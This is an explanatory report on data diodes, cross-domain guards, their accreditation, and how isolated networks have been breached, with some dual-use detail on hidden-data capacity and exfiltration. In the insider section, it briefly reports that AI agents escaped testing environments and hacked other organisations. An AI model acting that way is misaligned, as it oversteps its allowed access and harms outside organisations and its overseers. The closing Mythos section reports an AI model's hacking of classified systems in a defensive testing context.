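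A designer can also put a diode between the filters. Suppose the first computer rebuilds incoming documents, the second checks the results against a simple schema, and the only cable out of the first leads through a diode to the second. A malicious document that takes over the first computer can send data to the high side only through the second, which rejects anything outside the schema. The wiring fixes the order of the steps, and the diodes stop a later computer from sending anything back to an earlier one.

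British guidance now treats this whole sequence as the thing to design. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) says that cross-domain security is "not just a single appliance" between two networks. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the centre describes a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves, and will gradually replace its older import and export patterns.

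### Guards that share a computer

The designs above use several physical computers, whereas a virtualised guard runs the separate parts on one. A program called a hypervisor divides the machine into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. One can serve the high side, another the low side, and a third can hold the filters. This saves space, weight and power, which matters in an aircraft, and it suits cloud data centres, where customers cannot install their own hardware.

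The drawback of running virtual machines on the same host is that software now provides the separation that used to come from having different machines. Cliche, Brock and colleagues explain in *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays* that one compromised virtual machine can compromise others on the host by abusing its privileges or by hiding an attack in network packets that pass all the address checks. The virtual networks connecting these machines usually don't inspect content. Sharing memory is faster, at more than 5 gigabits per second, but leaves nowhere to insert a filter.

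Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues argue in *vCDS* that most existing products are sealed boxes for physically isolated rooms, and that outsiders cannot check their specifications or test results. They try to make the separation more trustworthy by running their alternative on seL4, a very small operating-system core with mathematical proofs that its code behaves as specified. The high side and the low side run as separate processes on it, and special processor features protect the high side's memory. Only the high side and the guard can use the network card.

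A proof about software depends on assumptions about the hardware underneath, so Daughety and colleagues go too far when they say that proven trustworthiness "cannot be broken". Their own list of threats includes leaks through the hardware's side effects. The proof also covers only the separation between processes, not whether a filter's rules can spot a secret in a document. The design addresses only confidentiality, so an organisation that wants to import files safely would need further protection against malware.

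Cliche and colleagues keep the virtual machines but move the checking into hardware. They use a chip that combines ordinary processor cores with a field-programmable gate array, which contains circuits that an engineer can configure for a particular job. Each virtual machine runs on its own core and can use only the memory assigned to that core. To send a message, the first machine writes it into one block of memory. A circuit reads the message and checks it against the formal grammar of JSON, a common text format for structured data. If the whole message passes, the circuit copies it to a second block, where the other machine can read it. Otherwise, it drops the message and clears both blocks.

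Malicious software on the sending machine cannot alter this path as it might alter a software filter. Cliche and colleagues report up to seven times the throughput of ordinary network software for short messages, and up to four times for longer ones. No message exceeded 1,472 bytes, and the speed tests used only valid messages, so they measured how fast the link is but not how well it stops attacks. Inspecting data takes more work than carrying it, and an earlier test of the same kind of grammar checker reached 24 megabits per second, about a twentieth of the 500 megabits at which Story and den Besten sent data through their $70 diode.

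A grammar check also covers only a message's structure. A message that gives a vehicle's latitude as 9,999 degrees is valid JSON, so the guard needs further rules to reject it. Whether it can have such rules depends on the kind of data.

### A position report and an office document

Suppose vehicles on a Secret network send position reports to an unclassified traffic system. Each report has five fields: a call sign, a time, a position, a status code and a classification label. Staff on the Secret network also want to send Word documents to the traffic system.

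| | Position report | Office document |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Five fields in a fixed order, each with a fixed length | Text, tables, pictures, styles, editing history and embedded files, in almost any number and order |
| Permitted values | A list or a range for every field | A list of permitted file types and a maximum size, but almost any text or picture |
| Classification | A dedicated field that must read "Unclassified" | Usually a line that the author typed |
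| Plausibility | The vehicle must be within driving distance of its last position | No general rule for whether a sentence or picture is plausible |
| Left for a person to judge | Whether outsiders may know where the vehicles are, decided once for all reports | Whether this document reveals anything sensitive, decided each time |

It is possible to calculate the most that a position report could ever carry. Suppose there are 64 call signs, and the time must be one of the last 60 minutes. The position must lie in a square 100 kilometres across and is given to the nearest 100 metres, so there are 1,000 × 1,000 possibilities. There are four status codes and only one permitted label. The number of different valid reports is

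64 × 60 × 1,000,000 × 4 × 1 = 15.36 billion.

The base-2 logarithm of the number of possible reports is 33.8, so no report can carry more than about 34 bits, even if an attacker controls the computer that writes it. At one report a minute, the limit is about 49,000 bits a day, or 6 kilobytes.

Tighter rules further reduce how much information a report can carry. Suppose the guard expects a report from a particular vehicle every minute, and the vehicle cannot exceed 80 kilometres an hour. The call sign and time then carry no information, because the guard already has both. The vehicle can have moved at most 1.33 kilometres since its last report, which leaves about 560 possible positions instead of a million. Including the four status codes, each report can carry at most about 11 bits. The timing of the reports could add a little, as it did with acknowledgements, unless the guard sends them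 on a fixed schedule.

A similar calculation gives no useful limit for the office document. A one-megabyte file contains 8 million bits, which the 34-bit reports would take more than five months to carry. Most of those bits have to follow the rules of the file format, but the guard can't determine in advance which of the others are harmless. People use documents for all kinds of text and pictures, so the guard has to accept nearly any of them.

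### What inspection cannot rule out

The Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate, concludes that there are "effectively unlimited" ways to encode hidden data within valid data, so a system that handles complex formats is "unlikely to eliminate the risk of data exfiltration entirely", though it can reduce how much gets out. This limit applies to deliberate concealment by someone who can choose what goes into the file. Guards do much better against accidental leaks, where the secret is usually in plain view or in a part of the file that the filters remove anyway.

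Better detection alone does not solve the problem, because a sender who learns which filters the guard uses can choose a method of concealment that they miss. Supporters of guards have a better answer, which is to reduce the sender's freedom. An organisation can replace free-form documents with forms whose fields have short lists of permitted values. Where it still needs documents, the guard can rebuild or convert them, which destroys hidden data that depends on the exact bytes of the original. Hidden data that depends on what the reader sees, such as the choice of words, may survive, because the conversion is meant to preserve the visible content. The guard can also limit how many files and how much data each sender may export, and raise an alarm when the volume changes.

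How much the restrictive format helps depends on the size of the secret, as with the leak through an acknowledgement line. At 34 bits per report, an attacker could extract a 256-bit encryption key in eight position reports, which would take eight minutes at one report a minute. A one-gigabyte database would take more than 400 years. Since even this very restrictive format does not protect the key, the guard's owner would have to store it where the reporting computer cannot read it.

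The burden falls mostly on the people who use the link. Someone has to write a schema for every permitted format, and Adam advises prospective buyers to check first whether they have the specifications for their own protocols and data formats. Waterfall Security concedes that most operators have to use whatever protocols their software suppliers provide. A contractor who needs an engineering drawing can't use a list of permitted codes instead, and an analyst may need the detail that a conversion removes. If the guard blocks too much ordinary work, staff have a reason to go back to USB sticks.

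## What it means for a guard or diode to be accredited

Approving a guard or diode for a classified network involves three separate activities. A laboratory evaluates the product, testers examine the installation on site, and an official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Strictly speaking, only the official's decision is accreditation, and US policy now usually calls it authorisation. Manufacturers, however, often call the device itself "accredited".

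| | What it has to settle | Who does it in the US military | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product evaluation | Whether the design works as specified and resists a skilled attacker | A certified laboratory, with penetration tests that the National Security Agency (NSA) runs or oversees | Whether a unit will install and configure it properly |
| Site test | Whether this installation and its surroundings are secure | Assessors at the site, sometimes with a team that plays the attacker | Whether the link is worth the remaining risk |
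| Risk acceptance | Whether the need for the link justifies the risk | The system's authorising official and a department-wide committee | Any flaws that the tests missed |

A laboratory can show that a diode passes nothing backwards, but someone still has to inspect the site to check that no ordinary network cable runs beside it. The official's signature makes a named person responsible for the decision, though it doesn't make the diode or the site any safer. A private company that used the same equipment to protect its own data, as some people propose for AI developers, would normally have to accept the risk itself.

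### Who sets the American rules

The NSA runs the National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office, which sets security requirements for cross-domain solutions and oversees their testing. According to Adam, the office has operated since 2017 and formally replaced an earlier joint office in February 2019. National Security Memorandum 8, the White House's *Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security, Department of Defense, and Intelligence Community* (2022), made the office responsible for advising every agency that owned a national security system and for running a single testing programme for the whole government. It also required agencies to keep an inventory of their cross-domain solutions, check that each had the latest authorised patches, and report any funding shortage that kept them from meeting the office's requirements.

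On 12 June 2026, President Trump replaced that memorandum with the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), which also rescinded a directive from 1990. NSA's web page *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* still lists the 1990 directive as a source of the office's authority.

The NSA's director is still responsible for testing cross-domain products but now sets the requirements through the Committee on National Security Systems, where the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the White House budget office also have seats. The new policy does not name the management office. The policy gave the committee until 10 September 2026 to decide which directives from the old regime to keep. A parallel review of the committee's own policies could lead to changes as late as 9 December, so parts of the procedure described below may soon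 be out of date.

The military's procedure comes from the Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015), usually called Instruction 8540.01. Adam still presented it as the governing policy in October 2024. Links to Top Secret intelligence networks must also meet the intelligence agencies' own rules.

### From a request to a working link

A military unit normally has to choose a product from the baseline list. Every product on the list has passed a laboratory assessment, and its sponsor has shown that its support is funded. A listing allows the unit to select the product but not to switch it on. Products move to a "sunset" list when a newer version replaces them, their parts go out of support, or they are found to have serious security problems. To use a sunset product, or one that was never on the baseline list, the unit needs a letter of exception and a plan for moving to a baseline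 product.

Suppose a unit wants to send the position reports from the previous section out of its Secret network to the unclassified traffic system. Adam divides the approval process into four phases:

1. Definition. The unit contacts the cross-domain support office for its part of the military. Together they confirm that the link is necessary and decide whether to use an existing service, buy a listed product, modify one or build something new.
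2. Verification. Engineers design the configuration and write down which data may cross. If the product is new, or has changed in a way that affects security, a certified laboratory tests it.
3. Validation. Officials estimate the risk, the unit installs the guard, and assessors test it on site. Officials then reassess the risk in light of the results.
4. Post-accreditation. The unit patches and monitors the guard, inspectors visit, and the unit seeks re-accreditation every year.

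In a laboratory assessment, the testers first estimate the time and cost, read the documentation and visit the developer. The developer then installs the product in the laboratory and trains the staff to use it. A full assessment covers every feature, including those the customer does not plan to use. For an updated product, a shorter "delta" assessment covers only the changes. *X-ARBITOR*, an announcement from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, says that its guard of that name went through months of laboratory assessment before it joined the baseline list.

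The developer and the unit must address every high-risk laboratory finding before the site test begins. Less serious problems may stay open if the unit has a plan to fix them, and these form part of the risk that officials accept.

Two approvals follow the site test. First, the authorising official for the unit decides whether the unit's system may operate with the guard. Then a department-wide risk committee, or a working group acting for it, decides whether the two domains may exchange data. The unit cannot make this second decision alone because an attacker who gets through its guard may reach networks that belong to others.

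The department-wide approval can last up to three years, so the "annual re-accreditation" in Adam's briefing is a simplification. Each year, the authorising official has to confirm that the unit still needs the link and has not changed its security settings. Reviewers also examine the unit's own assessment of its vulnerabilities. Inspectors visit at least once every three years.

Adam estimates that building a new cross-domain solution takes "at least 2-5 years" and costs millions of dollars. The time estimate covers the whole development programme, so it doesn't show how long officials take to approve a finished product. Buying a listed product is usually the cheapest and fastest option, and modifying one generally costs less than building a new one. The Department of Defense allows new development only when no other option can meet the need.

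Spending continues after approval. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a cross-domain solution is likely to cost significantly more to run than other systems of similar size. Buyers often forget to budget for a secure supply chain, secure transport and disposal, staff with security clearances, and specialists who know how to administer the equipment.

### What Raise the Bar demands

A product must comply with Raise the Bar, the management office's programme of requirements for the design, testing and use of cross-domain solutions, to join the baseline list. The NSA intends the programme to cover all solutions that protect US classified information and all those sold for export. The Department of the Army (2024) requires its organisations to "strictly adhere" to it.

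The full text of Raise the Bar is on Intelink, a government information service closed to outsiders. Public knowledge of it comes mostly from briefings and from companies that sell compliant products. Some of the surrounding rules are public. Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution Assessment & Authorization* explains that assessors also use NIST's risk management framework and a set of cross-domain controls issued by the Committee on National Security Systems.

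Its best-known requirement concerns links to networks where attackers are likely to be active. Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* says the programme recognises hardware-enforced one-way transfer as essential when either end of the link is a less trusted network, such as the internet. Software that blocks return traffic would not be enough. Owl sells diodes, so it has a commercial interest in this requirement. But Adam lists a separate NSA document with technical requirements for one-way taps and diodes, so the government does treat them as a distinct class of equipment.

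The RAIN rules for filters, described in the previous section, are also part of the programme. Another document on Adam's list covers how to isolate the networks where developers build and test their products. An attacker who altered a guard's code before delivery would not need to defeat its filters later.

The latest version Adam names is 4.1, dated 11 July 2022. He says the office updates the requirements every year, but his October 2024 slides still list that version. A newer one may be on Intelink.

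No public document gives a single date by which every installation must comply. The 2022 White House memorandum directed agencies to draw up their own plans and milestones, and the 2026 policy that replaced it sets no deadline for Raise the Bar.

Owl says the programme has made designs more complex, will affect cost and performance, and will drive some vendors out of the market. The complexity is also a security concern because, although extra filters and diodes make it less likely that one failure will expose the network, they give testers more code and connections to examine. The Australian Cyber Security Centre therefore asks designers to keep a cross-domain solution as simple as its purpose allows. It accepts that relaxing a control can sometimes improve security, if the designer can show that the simpler system still achieves what the control was for.

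### Why a diode can earn a higher rating than a guard

Many countries evaluate security products under the Common Criteria, an international standard. The manufacturer writes a "security target", which states what the product is supposed to protect and against which threats. A licensed laboratory then checks the product against that document. The result includes an Evaluation Assurance Level, from EAL1 to EAL7, which describes how thoroughly the laboratory checked the manufacturer's claims, not how much protection the product provides.

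At EAL1, evaluators mainly test whether the product's functions match its documentation. By EAL4, they also study its detailed design and at least part of its source code. EAL7 requires a mathematical description of the design and a proof that it has the stated security properties. Some commercial diodes have EAL7 certificates.

A diode is well suited to this kind of proof because its main claim fits into one equation. Let *x* be everything the sending side does, let *y* be everything the receiving side does, and let *O(x, y)* be what the sending side can observe through the link. The diode works if, for every *x* and for any two possible behaviours *y* and *y′* of the receiving side,

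*O(x, y)* = *O(x, y′)*.

Nothing that happens on the receiving side can change what is observable on the sending side. For an optical diode, this follows from the two physical facts that Stevens told inspectors to check, regardless of the software running on either side.

A guard's claim is much harder to state. Let *R* be the set of messages that its rules allow. Engineers may be able to prove that only messages in *R* can get through. For the five-field position report, this is quite realistic, since *R* has a short and exact definition. But the owner actually wants the guard to release only messages in another set, *S*, which contains the messages that reveal nothing sensitive. To show that the guard is safe, somebody would have to prove that

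*R* ⊆ *S*,

meaning that every message the rules allow is also harmless. Nobody can write an exact definition of *S* for ordinary documents, so there is nothing to prove the rules against.

A guard also has far more parts that can change than a diode does. If an administrator can turn 20 features on or off independently, the guard has 2²⁰ possible configurations, or just over a million, while a simple diode has one. Each patch or new file format changes the software that the evaluators examined.

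The Australian Cyber Security Centre makes the same practical distinction between components and whole cross-domain solutions. It strongly encourages the use of components, such as diodes, that have passed the government's High Assurance evaluation, but considers a whole solution unlikely to go through that programme. It says that establishing a high level of assurance becomes "increasingly difficult" as components become more complex.

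A manufacturer can still build a guard from highly rated parts. Green Hills Software says that its INTEGRITY-178 operating system achieved EAL6+, where the plus sign means that the evaluation included some requirements beyond those of EAL6. The operating system runs inside a product on the US baseline list. Its rating supports the claim that programs on the same computer stay separate, but provides no evidence that a filter on that computer can recognise a secret.

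Comparing the ratings of different kinds of device can therefore mislead a buyer. An EAL7 diode will reliably carry a malicious document in the permitted direction, while a guard with a much lower rating might stop it.

### Rules in New Zealand, Australia and Britain

New Zealand publishes a table that tells agencies which diode to use for each pair of networks. According to GCSB's *Diodes* (2025), part of the government's security manual, the rules are:

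| High side | Low side | Diode required |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Unclassified or Restricted | EAL2, or one evaluated against a protection profile |
| Confidential, Secret or Top Secret | Any network of the same or lower classification | High assurance |

A protection profile is a standard set of requirements for one type of product, so each manufacturer doesn't have to write its own. The manual treats "high assurance" as a separate category and does not equate it with any particular EAL. An agency that connects a "New Zealand Eyes Only" network to a foreign one must use a diode of at least EAL4 and also meet the ordinary rules.

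The table is easy to apply, but the diode level depends only on the classifications. A link that carries a few temperature readings needs the same diode level as one that carries thousands of documents, if the classifications are the same.

The manual's advice to monitor data volume is a "should", whereas using the right diode is a "must". Suppose a diode normally carries 2 gigabytes of logs out of a network each day, and the agency sets an alarm for anything more than 10% above that. An intruder who sent out a 50-gigabyte database in one day would set off the alarm. But the intruder could avoid it by adding just under 200 megabytes a day, and would finish in a little over eight months. Volume checks therefore need a long-term total as well as a daily limit.

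The Australian Cyber Security Centre starts from the risk of the particular link and asks the owner to identify the threats, choose controls to match and put the whole system through a formal assessment. The owner should also allow time for this in the project schedule and plan for what happens if the system fails or the assessors find an unacceptable risk. An organisation that connects a Secret or Top Secret network without an assured cross-domain solution goes against the government's security manual "at their own risk". This approach can account for details that New Zealand's table leaves out, but it depends more on the judgement of the people who assess the risk.

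The UK National Cyber Security Centre publishes principles for cross-domain solutions. Its 2026 guidance covers the whole route between two networks, so a certificate for one device covers only part of what the guidance addresses. Manufacturers can explain how their products meet the principles, as Everfox did in its 2024 brochure, but such an explanation is not a government evaluation.

### Approval for one use does not cover another

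The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists "one size fits all" among the common misconceptions about cross-domain solutions. An organisation may reuse the equipment, but the decision to accept the risk does not automatically transfer with it.

Suppose the unit with the position reports lends its approved guard to an intelligence headquarters, which wants to send Word documents to a foreign partner. The laboratory's findings about the hardware still hold. But the headquarters needs new rules for documents, its secrets are more valuable, and the partner's network may be connected to other networks. The first unit's officials accepted the risk that someone might hide 34 bits in a position report, but they did not consider how much someone could hide in a Word document.

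Even if the guard stays where it is, a new connection elsewhere can make the original decision out of date. If the traffic system later gets a link to the internet, anything that leaks through the guard could travel much further. The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells owners to look for such onward connections when they assess the risk.

The Department of Defense tries to avoid unnecessary retesting, so when a product moves to a new setting, testers repeat only the checks that the new setting affects. A unit that wants many copies of the same installation, for example in a fleet of vehicles, can get approval for a fixed number of them at once. Because the original approval is narrow, the unit has to show that all the copies have the same hardware, software, configuration, data types, filters and classification levels, and that they face matching risks.

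A recent authorisation at the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs networks for the US military, also covers a particular use. DISA engineers created Citadel, a set of shared software development tools. According to AFCEA, a military communications association, they wanted a software factory on the classified network SIPRnet because the Pentagon had no department-wide one there. At the time, developers had to move their work from unclassified systems to the classified side, often by burning it to CDs.

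Mohseni (2025), in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*, reports that DISA gained approval to use Amazon Web Services' cross-domain solution in its software factory, Citadel, where it moves data between the unclassified and classified parts. The approval therefore concerns Amazon's product in DISA's environment, so another agency could not cite it as permission to connect its own networks through the same product.

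Citadel's customers may have an easier time, because Instruction 8540.01 allows a new customer to join an approved shared service without further approval if neither the service's authorisation nor its configuration has to change. Mohseni does not say how long the approval took, which filters the product uses or what risks officials accepted.

### The complaint that accreditation is slow and secretive

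Some of the sharpest criticism comes from the US Army, whose *Army Cross Domain Solution as a Service Policy* (2025) says existing processes have "weakened the Army's ability to quickly approve, deliver and operationalize" large shared solutions. The policy makes one agency responsible for all the Army's cloud cross-domain services outside the intelligence networks. Other units have to use that agency's services unless the chief information officer grants a waiver.

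Sharing an approved service should save time because fewer units have to go through the whole accreditation process, but it also concentrates the risk. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a solution serving an entire organisation has more connections to attack and makes it harder to keep different flows of data apart.

Defenders of the process can point out that a failed guard may expose networks whose owners never agreed to the risk. In GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Centralizes Cyber Oversight of Nat Sec Systems*, a commentator named Baidwan calls the extra requirements for cross-domain and other sensitive systems "necessary friction". For an urgent mission, the chair of the department's working group can grant a temporary approval within 24 to 48 hours. This speeds up the decision but not the testing, so officials may have to accept the risk with less evidence.

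The case for secrecy is strongest for the details of individual installations. An attacker who knew which filters protected a particular link, and which flaws the testers had left open, could prepare a file to get past those filters. The case is weaker for general requirements. New Zealand publishes its diode levels and Australia publishes its design principles, though both are probably less detailed than Raise the Bar. Secrecy also stops independent researchers from finding mistakes in the requirements, which is part of Daughety and colleagues' objection to existing products.

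Outsiders cannot judge how much the delays improve security. The NSA's public page does not show how many products fail their assessments, how serious the flaws are, or how often an approved guard lets through something it should have stopped. An attacker would learn little about any one installation if these totals were published.

Delay can also reduce security directly. Adam says that owners must patch their cross-domain solutions regularly, but the Department of Defense requires reviewers to approve changes to a working device in advance. This prevents a careless update from disabling a filter, but it can also leave a known flaw open until the patch is approved.

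The rules for removable media make a slow approval process even more harmful. A military unit needs department-wide approval to connect two domains through a guard, but its own authorising official can permit staff to carry data across on disks or USB sticks. If the guard takes too long to approve, the unit can easily get permission to use the less controlled method.

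## How isolated networks have been breached

In most publicly known breaches of isolated networks, the data crossed on removable media and never went near a diode or guard. To learn what a breach implies for the equipment, investigators have to find out what gave way. There are four possibilities:

- The hardware failed, and data passed through a diode against its permitted direction.
- The software around the hardware failed, for example because an attacker took over a proxy, a filter or an administration page.
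- The equipment worked as designed, but its rules let something harmful through.
- The data took a path that avoided the equipment.

Each calls for a different remedy. Banning USB sticks, for example, does not fix a bug in a filter. The table sorts eight public cases this way. The last three are weaknesses that became public without any known breach of an isolated network.

| Case | What crossed, and which way | Was a diode or guard in the way? | What gave way |
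|---|---|---|---|
| US military networks, 2008 | A worm went in. Whether data came out is unclear | No, the worm arrived on a flash drive | The path |
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Sabotage software went into an Iranian uranium plant | None reported | The path |
| Chelsea Manning, 2010 | Military reports and diplomatic cables came out | No, they left on CDs | The path |
| Edward Snowden, 2013 | NSA documents came out | No, they reportedly left on removable media | The path |
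| GoldenJackal, from 2019 | Espionage tools went in to bring files out | None reported | The path |
| Fox DataDiode, 2014 | Nothing known | The flaw was in the diode's proxy server | Software |
| genugate, 2021 | Nothing known | The flaw was in a firewall that inspects content | Software |
| SolarWinds update, 2020 | Nothing known to have entered an isolated network | A guard that trusted the maker's signature would have passed it | The rules |

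In none of these cases did data travel backwards through a diode.

### Infections that people carried in

In 2008, someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Lynn (2010), then US deputy defence secretary, wrote in *Defending a New Domain* that a foreign intelligence agency had put malicious code on the drive and that the code spread undetected through classified and unclassified systems. Lynn later said that someone had used the drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one, and that the Defence Department had not previously thought anyone could penetrate its classified networks.

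The worm, agent.btz, was unsophisticated. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) describes it as a variant of a three-year-old worm that Symantec had rated a very low risk. The Pentagon still needed nearly 14 months to remove it, partly because nobody knew what was on the networks. General Kevin Chilton, who ran US Strategic Command, asked how many computers there were and still had no answer after more than a month.

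Antivirus companies already knew this family of worms, so a guard with an ordinary virus scanner would have had a fair chance of stopping the file. But the file came in on a flash drive, which bypassed any scanner at the boundary.

It is less clear that the isolation failed to keep information in. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) reported that investigators first noticed the worm because it was trying to contact its creator from inside the classified network. But the Secret and Top Secret networks had only minimal connections to the internet, and an officer who worked on the clean-up told Shachtman that it was unclear whether any information got out. Some of those who fought the worm also doubted that a hostile government was behind it. Lynn replied that it was "tied to a foreign intelligence service" but would not discuss the evidence.

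Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz without needing to send any data out. A Belarusian antivirus company discovered the malware in 2010, after it had reached the plant. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, and most analysts think the malware arrived on removable media, probably through contractors. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. By outside estimates, Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges.

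An inward diode would not have prevented this, because the attackers behind Stuxnet had planned the sabotage in advance and did not depend on a reply. An outward diode would have blocked any attempt to send the malware in through that link, but a technician could still have carried it in on a USB stick. Remote monitoring through the outward diode might not have raised the alarm either. If the infected controllers supplied the readings, analysts on the other side would have seen the same false numbers as the operators.

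### Insiders who carried data out

The Pentagon banned thumb drives and similar devices from November 2008 to February 2010. The ban did not cover CDs, which military staff commonly used to move files between networks. In early 2010, Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied classified material onto CDs and later gave it to WikiLeaks. The material included about 250,000 diplomatic cables and nearly 500,000 reports from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Washington Post, quoted in emptywheel's *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks* (2011), observed that the defences the military built after the 2008 infection did not prevent the transfer.

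The size of the bypass matters as much as its existence. The position-report link described earlier could carry at most about 49,000 bits a day. A single 700-megabyte CD holds 5.6 billion bits, which would take

5.6 × 10⁹ ÷ 48,960 ≈ 114,000 days,

or 313 years, to cross that link. An organisation could spend millions of dollars on such a guard and lose the benefit to one computer with a CD burner.

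By March 2011, the Pentagon had disabled writing to removable media on about 88% of the computers on SIPRNet, the Secret network. It kept the ability on the remaining 12%, with stricter controls, because some staff still needed to move data by hand.

Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator privileges at an NSA site in Hawaii, took a large number of documents from the agency's classified network and gave some of them to journalists in 2013. The House Intelligence Committee later put the number taken at more than 1.5 million, a figure his defenders dispute. He reportedly carried the documents out on removable media, so filters at the network's border could not inspect them.

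After the disclosures, the NSA began to require two people for some administrators' work. The same rule makes sense for a guard, because an administrator who can edit its filters alone can get around them without a USB stick. The guard would still be working as configured, so the breach would be a failure of the rules.

An insider may now also be a program. DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (September 2026) reported that several leading AI companies had disclosed that their own AI agents escaped testing environments and hacked other organisations. Anthropic had just reported its fourth such incident, which it had missed in an initial review. Software usually isolates such environments, so the escapes are not evidence against diodes, but they do mean that the owner of an isolated network can't assume every intruder will come from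 outside.

### Espionage tools that cross air gaps

Spies have developed malware specifically to breach networks with no outside connection. In 2021, the security company ESET reviewed 17 of these toolkits and found that every one used USB drives to carry data across the air gap. Academic researchers have shown in laboratories that an infected computer can also leak data through sound, light or radio waves, but ESET found no case of this in a real attack.

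GoldenJackal, one of the better-documented groups, targeted isolated systems at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from at least August 2019, according to an article quoted in ArnoldIT's *The GoldenJackals Are Running Free* (2024). The group had separate tools for collecting, processing and sending out files. ESET, which published the original research, also found a newer set of GoldenJackal tools at a European government organisation, where the group was active from 2022 to 2024.

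A USB stick carried back and forth between an isolated network and an outside one gives an attacker a slow two-way link. A diode that passes data only inward would still let an infected file in, but it would let no stolen files out. That advantage lasts only if staff stop using USB sticks, and they will probably stop only if the diode handles the transfers they need.

The embassy case also shows that buyers can learn little about guards from counting incidents. If the embassy's isolated computers had no diode or guard, the spies chose the USB route because it carried the only regular traffic, not because a guard was too difficult to beat.

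### Flaws in proxies and content-inspecting products

Published advisories reveal flaws even when no attacker is known to have used them. In 2014, the US government's emergency response team for industrial control systems issued one about the Fox DataDiode, from the Dutch company Fox-IT. The flaw was in the web page for administering the proxy server beside the diode. An attacker who tricked a logged-in administrator into opening a malicious page could make the administrator's browser change the proxy's settings. Fox-IT released a fix.

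An attacker who used the flaw to change the proxy's settings might disrupt transfers or redirect files on that side, but light still could not travel backwards through the diode. The harm depended on which proxy the attacker reached. Control of the sending proxy on an outward diode could let the attacker control what left the network, while an attack on the receiving proxy could leave people who relied on the link with false or missing data.

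In 2021, the Austrian security company SEC Consult reported a more serious flaw in genugate, a German firewall for sensitive government and industrial networks. Genugate is closer to a guard than the ordinary firewalls described earlier, because it terminates connections and inspects their content. The flaw let anyone who could reach its administration page log in as any user, including the one with full control. The manufacturer, genua, had a fix ready before SEC Consult published the details.

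The firewall had a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+, so even a fairly thorough evaluation can miss a basic error in a login page. But the conditions of its approved use also required a separate network for administration. In an installation that met them, an attacker on the low side could not have reached the vulnerable page. Since a site's layout can block an attack that the product itself would allow, there is good reason to test the product and the layout separately.

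Both flaws were in administration pages, not in the filters. These pages are easy to overlook because no customer data passes through them, but whoever controls them can change what the filters do.

### Rules that let the wrong thing through

A failure of the rules can be much harder to notice, because the equipment behaves correctly and its logs look normal. In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had hidden malicious code in an update for Orion, a network management program from the US company SolarWinds. Unaware of the code, SolarWinds signed the update and sent it to customers as usual, and up to 18,000 installed it.

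An import guard that accepted any Orion update with a valid SolarWinds signature would have let the compromised update into an isolated network, because the signature was genuine. The guard's log would have recorded a successful check. Adding a second guard from another manufacturer would not have helped if it applied the same rule.

Isolation would still have limited the damage. The code waited for instructions from the internet, and it could not have contacted its controllers from behind an inward diode with no other connection. Agent.btz may have been cut off in the same way in 2008. Malware that carried all its instructions with it, as Stuxnet did, could still do damage through the same import route.

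To reduce this risk, the network's owner could delay imports long enough for others to discover a bad update, or run each update in a test network first. But attackers kept the SolarWinds code hidden for months, and every month of delay would leave other, known flaws unpatched.

### The Mythos test of classified US systems

In June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, appeared to describe a larger failure than any of these. He said that Mythos, an Anthropic AI model with strong hacking abilities, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

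The public claim is Senator Warner's account of what a general said. He made the remark, which was not testimony, on 11 June at a hearing on AI and the economy, while arguing that the government should test the most advanced AI models before release. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, one from a technology trade association and three from policy institutes, and none from the NSA or Anthropic.

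An anonymous US official later confirmed part of it, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together, and that it had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

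The Economist then quoted Warner, and social media users turned the quotation into a claim that Mythos had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* describes the event as an internal exercise in which the NSA used Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own networks. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said it would be a mistake to take Warner's words literally and that the result "surely depends" on other tools and very particular conditions. His explanation sounds like an informed guess, since he did not claim to have seen the test results.

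Mythos found flaws quickly in the test, but nobody involved has said publicly where it started, which matters more for guards than how long it took. If the testers gave it an ordinary user's account on a classified network, it could have moved from one system to the next without passing through a guard. If they gave it copies of the software to examine, it may never have touched a working network. The test would show that a guard had failed only if Mythos started on a less sensitive network and reached a more sensitive one through an approved link.

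Warner's phrase "classified systems" is also inconclusive, because a single classified network contains many systems, and an intruder could break into most of them without leaving the network.

Even the mildest version is a problem for owners who rely on a strong border around weak computers. The 2008 worm spread widely even though it was old and simple. An intruder with abilities like those of Mythos could probably do much more from one infected computer before anyone noticed. This makes it more important to control what comes in and to have hardware that stops data from going back out.

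### What the surge in software flaws means for guards

Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, said in September 2026 that the number of zero-day vulnerabilities had risen tenfold. These are flaws that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix. DefenseScoop reported that Stanton also said AI now makes it possible to chain together seemingly insignificant flaws to achieve something serious.

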